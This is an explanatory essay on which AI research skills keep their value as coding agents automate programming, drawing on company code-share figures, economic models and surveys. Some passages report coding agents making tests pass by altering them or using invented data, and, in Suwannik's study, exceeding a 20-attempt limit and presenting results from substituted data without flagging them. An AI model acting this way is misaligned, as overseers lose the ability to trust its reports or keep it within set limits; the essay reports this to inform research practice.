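# Which research skills keep their value as AI automates coding

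## How a research project divides into skills, and how much of the coding AI now does

Research on AI systems involves a lot of programming. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. To test an idea about one, a researcher needs code to prepare data, train or adjust the model, give it test questions and tabulate the answers. Since 2025, coding agents have taken over much of this programming at the leading AI companies. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Programmers who worked with chatbots in 2023 copied short snippets into their editors by hand, whereas an agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again.

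Researchers therefore want to know which of their other skills will keep their value, and whether coding will keep any. The argument is mostly about four skills: engineering proficiency, question formulation, experimental design, and interpreting systems that nobody can read directly. They are easiest to tell apart in a single small study.

### A study of flattery, from start to finish

Question formulation is the skill of turning a vague concern into a question that matters and that available means can answer. Suppose a researcher notices that chatbots flatter their users and suspects that the flattery does some wider harm. "Harm" could mean almost anything, so the researcher might ask whether training a language model on flattering replies makes it less accurate on unrelated questions. A small team can train a small model, and factual accuracy is easy to score. Either answer would be useful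 to companies that tune their models to please users. A drop in accuracy would reveal a side effect they may have missed, while steady accuracy would let them treat flattery as a problem of tone.

The next skill is experimental design, which means choosing comparisons, measures, samples and controls so that the result can distinguish between rival explanations. A good design here trains one copy of the model on flattering replies and another on plain replies to the same prompts, of about the same length, and compares the two copies. Comparing the same model before and after the flattery training would be weaker, because further training on any narrow set of conversations can make a model worse at other things. The test questions should contain no opinion from the user, because the flattering copy could otherwise lose points merely by agreeing with a mistaken user, which is a different effect.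 The test also needs enough questions. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 70%, chance alone can shift the gap between two models by about 4 percentage points in either direction (a 95% interval, treating the two sets of answers as independent), so a drop of 2 points would be weak evidence of a real difference. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points.

Engineering proficiency is the ability to build, debug, speed up and maintain the software that research runs on. In the flattery study, that software includes the script that assembles the two sets of replies, the training code, and the program that gives the model questions and scores its answers. When a training job crashes, someone has to find out why, but crashes are at least easy to notice. One researcher interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) singled out bugs that produce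 wrong results without raising an error. The flattery study could easily have one. Suppose the scoring program only accepts answers that begin with a letter from A to D, and the flattering model begins with "What a great question!" The program would mark correct answers as wrong, and the results table would show the fall in accuracy that the researcher was hoping to find.

Suppose the scoring is sound and accuracy has still fallen by 5 points. The model may have lost knowledge, it may still have the knowledge but favour whichever answer sounds most agreeable, or it may have picked up a habit of answering too quickly. The researcher cannot tell which explanation is right from the scores alone. The code won't settle it either, because a language model is a black-box system, meaning that people can observe its behaviour but cannot directly read its workings, which are a very large set of unlabelled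 numbers adjusted by training. Interpretation therefore means proposing explanations and finding further evidence to distinguish them. For example, the researcher could ask the flattering model the same questions with an instruction to answer bluntly. If accuracy recovers, the model probably had the knowledge all along.

Researchers use two broader abilities throughout the project. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their outcomes, such as picking this question out of twenty possible ones about flattery. Research judgment includes taste, along with deciding which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. A researcher with good judgment distrusts that first 5-point drop until they have ruled out the scoring program as its cause.

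In practice the stages overlap. The eight researchers Owen interviewed described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and results that they repeat many times. The skills overlap too. For example, whoever writes the scoring program must decide whether "probably Canberra" counts as a correct answer to a question about Australia's capital. That is a decision about experimental design, and a coding agent may well make it without telling anyone.

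### Tasks with an automatic check and tasks without one

A verifiable task is one whose success an automatic check can score. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how far its AI, Claude, now contributes to building the next Claude, describes a good example. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, without needing a human. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative than the 52 times figure alone.

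An open-ended task has no automatic check, and deciding what counts as success is part of the work. Two examples from the flattery study are deciding whether flattery is worth studying and whether a 5-point drop is evidence of lost knowledge. By contrast, making the scoring program run twice as fast with identical output is a verifiable task.

The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest, for two reasons. First, checks can be weak. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI tools often make tests pass by altering them or feeding them invented data, without solving the problem. Second, people use "open-ended" loosely. Anthropic applies the word to problems with no clear specification, where the engineer does not know what the answer will look like. It reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding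 tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. But the result could be checked by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. On the stricter definition, the task is closer to the verifiable kind, and the 76% is weak evidence about tasks like choosing the flattery question.

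### How much of the code AI writes

Before Claude Code launched as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low-single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its method for attributing lines has gaps, and some of the lines not credited to Claude were generated by other software rather than typed by a person. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but theirs includes scripts and experimental code.

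The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

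If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote four fifths of it, the remaining fifth is still 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Either engineers now type more code than they used to, or a good part of that fifth is also AI-written but was not counted as such. The second explanation is far more likely. One employee quoted in the essay had not written any code for about five months.

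The prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing gives newer figures. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to 30 September was more than 45 times that of 2024. Probably not all of the jump from 8 times to 45 times in a single quarter is growth. The earlier figure counted merged lines for the typical engineer, while the later one is an average of code "contributed". A few people running many agents could pull that average far above what is typical. Infobae points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution in the prospectus, or make clear how much of the generated code reaches production without human changes. Still, the company's internal use of Claude did climb steeply.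 Its value, at the prices Anthropic charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

Google's figures cover a longer period and show steadier growth. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). The share was 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* adds that human developers review the generated code. Six months later, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited the April figure. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, Pichai said that teams working on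 Chrome, Ads and Search had used Google's newest model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to a secondhand account in The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. That increase is far smaller than 45 times, though the baseline is presumably recent months rather than 2024.

All of these numbers come from the companies themselves, and both companies sell the coding tools. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The companies also count different things, so ranking them by percentage would be misleading.

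Surveys of programmers elsewhere give lower figures. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about their previous month's work. ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入* reports that agents had fully generated about 47% of the code on average, and that only 22% of developers left more than four fifths of their code to agents. Experienced developers delegated the most, with 25% of those with six or more years' experience leaving more than four fifths to agents, compared with 18% of those with one or two years. Developers working mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% of their code by hand with no AI help. These figures are estimates from memory, and JetBrains also sells AI tools, but they make it hard to treat Anthropic's codebase as typical of programming in general.

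### What AI researchers expected in 2024

People distinguished engineering from research before coding agents became this capable. Anthropic uses the usual distinction, in which engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, while research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Bridgeford and colleagues make a similar distinction for scientific software, between framing a problem in terms that a program can handle and translating the solution into a programming language.

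Owen's interviews for the research institute Epoch AI, published in August 2024, are the usual reference for how this split relates to automation. His eight interviewees came from industry, nonprofit and academic laboratories. Their accounts suggested that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but take relatively little of a project's time, while coding and debugging are just as important and take far longer, even for senior people. The full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), adds that participants thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and that all eight expected engineering to drive any automation over the next five years.

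The participants disagreed widely about the pace of automation. Two expected that within five years agents would implement code and experiments from a plain-language description. Based on how they said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest effects, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four foresaw better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. Reliability was among the obstacles participants named. One asked whether an agent's report that a new method failed would mean that the method had failed or that the agent had made a mistake.

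The eight interviewees were right about the order of events, but most underestimated the speed. Google announced its first figure, 25%, two months after the interviews appeared. Less than two years after the interviews, Anthropic was describing something close to what the two optimists had expected for 2029. Its research staff estimated a fourfold gain, which would far exceed the 50% ceiling even if they had overestimated it by a factor of two. The comparison is limited because eight people are a small sample and their predictions were likeliest to come true early at a company that builds coding agents. The question about reliability also remains. By August 2026, the mood had shifted. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 AI researchers, described people at the top companies as most worried about automating their own jobs.

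### Three answers in dispute

If hypotheses are vital and quick to form, while code takes a long time to write and can be automated, then judgment seems likely to keep its value longer than engineering skill. Agents would write the code, and people would still choose problems, interpret results and decide when to stop. Anthropic takes roughly this view of the present, and says humans have an advantage in research taste and judgment "for now".

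Others hold that good judgment still depends on engineering knowledge, even when people no longer type the code. Bridgeford and colleagues tell scientists to become fluent in at least one programming language before relying on AI tools, arguing that nobody can guide or review what they do not understand. For example, a researcher who has never written a scoring program may not think to check how an AI-written one handles the phrase "What a great question!"

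AI might also automate both. Anthropic itself suggests that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

Part of the disagreement is over what "lasting" means, since people could stay better than machines at a task that employers pay little for. Some of the answers are also compatible. Someone could believe that good judgment depends on engineering knowledge today and that AI systems will have both within a few years.

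## What it means for a skill to keep its value

Someone who predicts that a research skill will last may mean that people are still better at it than AI, that people have a comparative advantage in it, or that employers pay more for it than before. Each of these can be true when the other two are false.

### Better, relatively better, better paid

Suppose a researcher can write 6 analysis scripts or vet 12 proposed experiments in a day, while a coding agent can write 5 scripts or vet 2 experiments. The researcher is better at both, but in the time each takes to write one script, the researcher could vet 2 experiments and the agent only 0.4. Because the agent gives up less vetting per script, it has what economists call a comparative advantage in writing scripts. A laboratory with plenty of experiments to vet therefore gets more done by leaving the scripts to the agent, and it has no reason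 to pay for the researcher's better coding skill.

Suppose a later agent can write 600 scripts or vet 24 experiments in a day, which makes it better than the researcher at both. In the time it takes to vet one experiment, the agent could write 25 scripts, while the researcher could write only half of one. People therefore now have the comparative advantage in vetting, even though they are worse at it. Their pay could still be very low. If the laboratory can rent as many agents as it likes for $100 a day each, it can get 12 experiments vetted for $50, so it won't pay a researcher who vets 12 a day more than that.

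Pay can also rise without either kind of advantage. For example, a rule might require a qualified statistician to check and sign every AI-written analysis of a drug trial. AI might check analyses more accurately than any statistician, and its lead might be bigger in checking than in the rest of the statistician's work. But if AI multiplies the number of analyses, companies will still compete for the few people allowed to sign them.

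Comparative advantage is a poor guide to dividing work between people and AI when handing it back and forth takes a lot of time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, lets AI run neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain, and shows that reasoning from comparative advantage can then fail. In the flattery study, for example, a person may be better than an agent at deciding how to score "probably Canberra", but that decision falls between writing the scoring program and running it. If the person needs half an hour to catch up on what the agent has done, the laboratory may prefer the agent's slightly worse decision. Choices in the middle of automated work may therefore pass to AI earlier than choices at the start, such as which question to study, or at the end.

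### A project of 100 hours

A project might need 100 hours of a researcher's time, with 60 for coding and 40 for judgment, which here means everything else from choosing the question to interpreting the result. If agents cut the coding to 6 hours, the project takes 46 hours. That is 2.17 times as fast, and judgment's share of the time rises from 40% to 87%.

Faster coding soon stops speeding up a research project much, because the rest of the work still takes just as long. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If coding takes 60 of a project's 100 hours and judgment takes the other 40, *p* is 0.6 and the factor can never exceed 2.5, even if coding takes no time at all.

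| Change to the project | Coding hours | Judgment hours | Total hours | Speed-up | Judgment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 | 40% |
| Coding 10 times as fast | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.17 | 87% |
| Coding 100 times as fast | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.46 | 99% |
| Free coding | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Coding 10 times as fast, and a quarter less time on judgment | 6 | 30 | 36 | 2.78 | 83% |

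Once coding takes 6 hours, judgment limits the pace of the whole process. Eliminating those 6 hours would save no more time than cutting the time spent on judgment by 15%.

The effect on people's work depends on how many projects the laboratory takes on. A team with 1,000 hours used to finish 10 projects, spending 600 hours on coding and 400 on judgment. With agents, it can finish almost 22 projects in the same time, spending about 130 hours on coding and 870 on judgment. The team would do more coding than before only if its number of projects rose more than tenfold, to over 100. At 40 hours of judgment per project, that would take more than 4,000 hours of judgment.

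Amdahl's law is also a way to check the estimate by Anthropic's research staff that they produce about four times as much with AI. To quadruple output per hour, AI has to remove at least three quarters of the hours each piece of work used to take. If coding took up 60% of the staff's time, output would rise only 2.5 times even if coding now took no time at all. Perhaps engineering used to take them more than 75%, which would fit what Owen's interviewees said about where their time went. AI may also be saving them some of the time they spent on judgment, or the estimate may be too high, as Anthropic itself suspects.

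The weakest assumption in the example is that judgment still takes 40 hours when somebody else writes the code. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, assumes that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a related group may then barely change output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to do better at the tasks they can't hand over. Writing the scoring program in the flattery study could be such a task. If a researcher who skipped it needed 55 hours of judgment instead of 40, the project would take 61 hours and the speed-up would fall from 2.17 to 1.64.

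### When one bad step ruins the result

Amdahl's law accounts for hours but not quality, and in research a single mistake can make everything else worthless. Economists describe such work with an O-ring model, in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Imas, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. It traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

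Suppose a project produces a usable result only when both the code and the judgment are sound, and each is sound 60% of the time. If the two are independent, 36% of projects succeed. Raising the reliability of judgment to 70% would bring that to 42%, a gain of 6 percentage points. If agents first raise the reliability of the code to 95%, the same improvement in judgment takes the success rate from 57% to 66.5%, a gain of 9.5 points. More reliable code therefore makes the improvement in judgment over 50% more valuable. An agent that introduces silent bugs has the opposite effect, lowering the value of every good question it is given.

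Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can concentrate on the others and do them better. The researcher in the 100-hour project could use the 54 saved hours to spend 94 hours on judgment instead of 40. The project would still take 100 hours, but the result might be much more reliable. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because automation increases the value of the bottleneck tasks that remain. They also argue that when tasks depend on one another, the common indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the automation risk of each task in a job, overstate how many people AI will displace.

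In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the payoff from automating the others, and a judgment task that now limits the value of the whole project is an attractive target for automation. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none of them, even when the machines improve smoothly. A laboratory might leave a group of tasks to people for years and then automate them all at once, so years without change would not be strong evidence that those tasks are safe from automation.

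### How much of the extra code reaches users

The best measurements of such a bottleneck so far come from ordinary software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, using data from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. This reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI tools undetected.

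A study of three generations of AI coding tools counted commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save as they work. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to about 140%, and agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, or finished versions.

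The gap between 180% and 30% is somewhat too wide. Unattended agents contribute to the first figure, but they could not publish releases themselves, so Demirer and colleagues estimated no effect on releases for them. The fairer comparison leaves those agents out and sets 140% more commits against 30% more releases, which is still a large loss along the way. The agents that work alongside developers show it stage by stage:

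| Stage of production | Increase after adopting agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Proposed changes ready for review | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

To explain the losses, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and further work, such as reviewing and coordinating. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25. A value above 1 would mean that much more code could largely make up for a shortage of human effort, while a value near 0 would mean that the two are needed in almost fixed proportions.

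With an elasticity below 1, even an infinite increase at one stage produces a finite gain at the next. In their formula the limit is (1 − θ) raised to the power σ/(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity and θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to the stage before it. Their estimates of 0.25 for σ and 0.75 for θ give a limit of about 1.59, or 59% more output at the next stage. After all five later stages, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10% if everything else stayed the same. Agents already raise releases by more than that, which the researchers attribute to agents also helping at later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The researchers call their model highly stylized and fitted it only to the autocomplete results, so the 10% is best read as an illustration of how tight such a bottleneck could be.

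The study has other limitations. Developers often adopt a tool just as they become busier, which would exaggerate its effect. In the same analysis of Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, commits were still up 23% after several months. That is far below the agents' effect on commits, but not far from their effect on releases. Counting releases also ignores their size, so a version with three times as many improvements still counts once. And the study covers published software, not research. It shows that something after the writing of code holds back output, but it doesn't measure how much of that is code review, testing, or deciding what is worth building, which is the only one of the three close to research taste.

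### When a scarce skill earns more

Economists call an input a complement if it becomes more useful when another input gets cheaper or more plentiful. Judgment looks like a complement to coding in both the 100-hour example and the O-ring model, but people with good judgment may not earn more as a result.

A skill's value depends heavily on how many people can supply it. Suppose a laboratory team has 1,000 hours, split equally among six people who only write code and four who only exercise judgment. With agents, 10 projects need just 60 hours of coding. The coders have 540 hours to spare, but the other four still have 400 hours between them, which is enough for only 10 projects. If the coders can learn to choose questions and interpret results, the shortage disappears without anyone's pay rising. Otherwise, the laboratory has to outbid its rivals for the few people who can do that work.

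The value of research time also depends on demand for projects. A laboratory that only wants 10 projects now needs 460 hours of work instead of 1,000, of which 400 are still judgment. It can cut staff, and it has no new reason to pay more for judgment. A laboratory that wants more projects may find that each additional project is worth less, because it tackled its best ideas first. An hour of work now produces 1/46 of a project instead of 1/100, so if the average project is worth less than 46% of what it was, an hour of the researcher's time has lost value despite the speed-up, even before the cost of running the agents.

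Data from app stores suggest how demand could fail to keep up with supply. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps during their first three months did not increase, and the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are worse or users have no more attention to give, and the researchers cannot tell which. Readers of research papers also have limited attention, although a laboratory that uses its own findings to build better models depends less on those readers.

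AI may also supply the scarce skill. If agents cut judgment from 40 hours to 4, the same factor by which they cut coding, the project takes 10 hours and judgment's share falls back to 40%, where it started. Something else, perhaps computing power, would become the bottleneck. Economic theory does not settle how likely that is. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) assumes that tools for thinking replace the skill of carrying out an idea, but leaves open whether they complement judgment.

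### Two kinds of clerk

Computers have already automated parts of many jobs, raising pay in some and lowering it in others. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that lost routine tasks to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they describe the inventory job as having become "more accessible but less lucrative".

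They attribute this to the different tasks that computers left in each job. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that take training to solve. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, such as working out prices and checking records, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

The formal model ranks tasks by the expertise they require, on a scale from 0 to 1. Workers can do only tasks at or below their own level. Tasks are grouped into occupations, and everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines have not taken over. Expertise therefore earns a higher wage partly by keeping other people out of the occupation. When a machine takes over a task, it replaces labour in that task and makes workers more productive in the rest. It can also remove a barrier to entry, which is the new element in the model.

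As automation takes over harder tasks, an occupation's wage rises as long as its hardest task still needs a person. Once a machine can do that task, anyone can do the remaining work, so new workers enter and the wage drops at once to the level of unskilled work.

Autor and Thompson tested these predictions on 303 American occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks each occupation had lost or gained, and rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer and more specialised words. In occupations that lost expert tasks, relative wages tended to fall and employment tended to rise, while occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to show the reverse. The method may work poorly for research, because much of research judgment is described in common words, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the method underrates specialised tasks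 described that way. One of their examples is a physicist's task of devising procedures to test materials, which is experimental design.

They also acknowledge another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks. Businesses may need only so much bookkeeping, like the laboratory that wants only 10 projects, so more productive clerks would mean fewer clerks. Their model rules this out by assumption.

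Whether a researcher resembles the accounting clerk or the inventory clerk depends on which part of the job fewer people can do. For a researcher who is known for clever experiments and writes adequate code, coding might sit at 0.5 on the scale and judgment at 0.8. Workers in the model are spread evenly along the scale, so a fifth of them can do this job. After agents take over the coding, a fifth can still do it, and each produces more. This researcher's pay should rise, as the accounting clerks' did.

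Now suppose an engineer's rare skill is keeping a training job running across thousands of chips, while colleagues decide what to train and why. Suppose the coding scores 0.8 and the rest of the job, such as launching runs and reporting results, scores 0.5. If agents take over the coding, half of all workers can do what remains. This engineer is then in the inventory clerk's position, even though the engineer and the researcher in the earlier example both have "researcher" in their job titles and lost the same task.

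Because the model ranks people on a single scale, anyone capable of the hardest task can also do the easier ones. This leaves out people who are brilliant at designing experiments but can't program. Many biologists, psychologists and statisticians fit that description, and the need to code has kept some of them out of AI research. A third possibility is that agents let them in, which would increase the supply of judgment and hold down its price, even for researchers who were only adequate coders. All of this also requires agents to remove the need for coding expertise, not just the typing. If someone still has to understand the code to approve it, coding remains a barrier to entry.

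### If AI can do all the essential work

The models so far leave some tasks to people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens when computers can do every task. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replicate each kind of work, and that the total supply of computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, which he discloses in the paper.

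He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. His examples are hospitality, crafts and, possibly, academic economics. In his model, AI eventually does all of the bottleneck work, so research isn't protected from automation by being essential, though people may continue to do some of it alongside AI. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with humans.

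Comparative advantage can still determine which work people do best to concentrate on, but it can't reserve bottleneck work for them. Restrepo argues that this is because computing power and the number of people grow at different rates. Suppose AI did all the coding and people did all the judgment. More computing power would increase the supply of code, but the supply of judgment would stay fixed by the number of people. Eventually, another unit of computing power would add more if it went into judgment than into coding, even if AI were inefficient at judgment.

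People still earn wages in this economy because computing power is scarce, and work done by people frees some of it for other uses. When AI supplies the same skill as a worker, the worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replicate that skill. If replicating a year of a researcher's judgment takes computing power that could otherwise produce $300,000 of goods, the researcher earns $300,000. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed, the wage falls to $150,000, even though the researcher's judgment is just as good. Restrepo finds that total wages would still be higher than before such AI existed, if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

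These results describe a distant limit and don't include dates. The path to that limit is more informative about the next few years. If computing power is the constraint, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually as workers move out of automated tasks. If the constraint is that nobody has yet worked out how to automate a task, wages can jump. Workers whose skill is the last unautomated part of a bottleneck earn a large premium until AI can do that part too. Rising pay for research judgment would therefore be good evidence that judgment is scarce now, but pay would rise in much the same way whether AI was a year or decades away from supplying that judgment.

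## Engineering proficiency: writing code and understanding it

Coding agents remove the need for engineering expertise only if people can direct them and check their work without it. Engineering proficiency has at least six parts: recalling syntax and libraries, implementing a specification, debugging, improving performance, designing systems, and verifying that code does what its author meant. Agents have progressed much further on some of these than on others.

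### What agents do and what people add

Syntax is the exact grammar of a programming language, and libraries are collections of ready-made code. Agents supply both on request. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) surveyed 48 people, most of them software engineers, between June and September 2026. The respondents rated the same activities with and without AI, and reported searching documentation less with it. Recognising what a line of code will do is easier than writing it from memory, but people still need to do it because lines that look alike can behave differently in two languages.

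Implementing a specification means turning a description of what a program should do into code that does it. The main evidence from inside a laboratory is Anthropic's 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. A copy of Claude scored a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic warns that the rate can change from month to month with the mix of tasks. A bigger weakness is that users only correct the mistakes they notice, so a session that produced a bug nobody noticed could count as a success. Even if the rate is accurate, about one session in four failed or needed a person to step in.

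Other engineers also have to understand the code and build on it. Many Anthropic employees, though not all, believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal, but this is opinion rather than measurement. At least one outside measurement is less favourable. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) summarises a study of open-source projects that adopted a coding agent. The projects sped up at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. Those where problems built up tended to develop more slowly later.

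Agents are strong at debugging when the fault produces an error message. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its earlier rate. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in their heads. Mali and colleagues' respondents also reported using debuggers, the tools that step through a running program line by line, less than before. People still contribute by suspecting a fault when nothing has crashed, as with the faulty scoring program in the flattery study.

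Agents are furthest ahead in improving code performance, as Claude's 52-fold speed-up of Anthropic's training code illustrates. People still choose the goal and the correctness checks. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, found that when a paper describes a software library instead of a benchmark result, an agent may improve the quality of the library's output rather than its speed unless someone names the function to speed up.

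Designing a system means deciding how to divide it into parts and what each part may assume about the others. The evidence on agents is thinnest for this skill. *It Still Takes a Programmer*, an essay by a long-time developer, argues that AI is good at reasoning about individual parts but poor at keeping track of the whole system. On this view, old design habits such as keeping parts independent and avoiding duplicated code matter just as much when agents write the code. The argument rests on experience and early experiments, not data. Mali and colleagues' respondents felt they had less control over code and design when working with AI, and the changes they reported were generally larger among those with at least five years' experience. The reduced sense of control could mean that agents make poor design decisions, or that they make decent ones without asking.

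Whether engineering knowledge keeps its value depends mostly on verification. Agents write tests and review code, but someone has to decide whether the tests check the right thing.

### Checking code against an intention

An automatic test can only check a program against expectations somebody wrote down, so it misses any that the researcher left unstated. In the flattery study, the researcher might ask an agent to score multiple-choice answers without saying how to score a correct answer that follows a compliment. If the agent writes both the scoring program and its tests, the sample answers in the tests may all begin with a letter from A to D. Every test then passes, but the results are still wrong. Deciding whether research code does what it should is therefore closer to an open-ended task than to the mechanical one of running tests.

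The researcher could catch this mistake by reading the code, or by reading 50 of the model's replies next to their scores, which takes no programming. But the researcher has to suspect the scoring program first, which is easier for someone who has written a few. Researchers are also more likely to investigate a disappointing result than a welcome one, so a bug that produces the effect they hoped for can survive for a long time.

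Suwannik had ChatGPT search for recent algorithms with public code and data, then told Claude Code to reproduce a result from each paper and beat it within 20 attempts. Claude Code reported an improvement on all eleven algorithms, each within a working day, including one that ran 193 times faster. Suwannik did not audit the code line by line or run it outside Claude Code, so the results are the agent's own reports. The agent sometimes misidentified data files or used an artificial dataset, and it presented plausible results without flagging that anything needed checking. In a network-security experiment, it more than doubled a defence's success rate, but on a simplified stand-in for the paper's proprietary simulator and with 50 test networks instead of 200. In another experiment, it made 38 attempts because it prioritized beating the paper over staying within the limit.

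Most of these problems concern which things the agent compared, so someone who knows the field and its data could spot them without being much of a programmer. Suwannik expects the skills that people value in a research assistant to shift away from implementation. His results are therefore better evidence that agents need a sceptical supervisor than that the supervisor needs to be able to code.

Fawzy and colleagues offer more direct evidence that coding practice matters. They surveyed 162 people who "vibe code", which means describing a program in plain language, running whatever the AI produces and asking again if it doesn't work. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals. All three groups rated the quality of AI-written code similarly and were about equally aware that it can look right while hiding problems. But about 45% of the professionals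 said they always check the code before using it, and only the group without training included people who never do. That group was also more likely to give up on a bug because they could not understand the code.

Professional status no longer predicted how often people check once the researchers accounted for AI use and weekly hours of programming without AI. Each step up in hours of unaided programming went with 15% higher odds of checking more often. From the lowest of the survey's six answer bands to the highest, that compounds to about double the odds, with a 95% range from 5% higher to almost four times as high. The answers are self-reported and don't show how well people check. The link may also exist because careful people are more likely to keep programming without AI, not because doing so makes them careful.

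Professional developers may be checking AI-written code too little. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, report on two round-tables they held in 2026, in Singapore in January and New York in June, each with about 30 to 40 people from universities and companies including Google, Meta and Amazon. Participants observed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with limited scrutiny, which makes reading it by hand an unreliable safeguard. They expected developers to rely instead on machine-checkable specifications written before the code. Agents can draft these too, inferring them from documentation, existing code and bug reports. The engineer then judges whether the specification captures what the user wants, especially when the tests, the specification and the code disagree.

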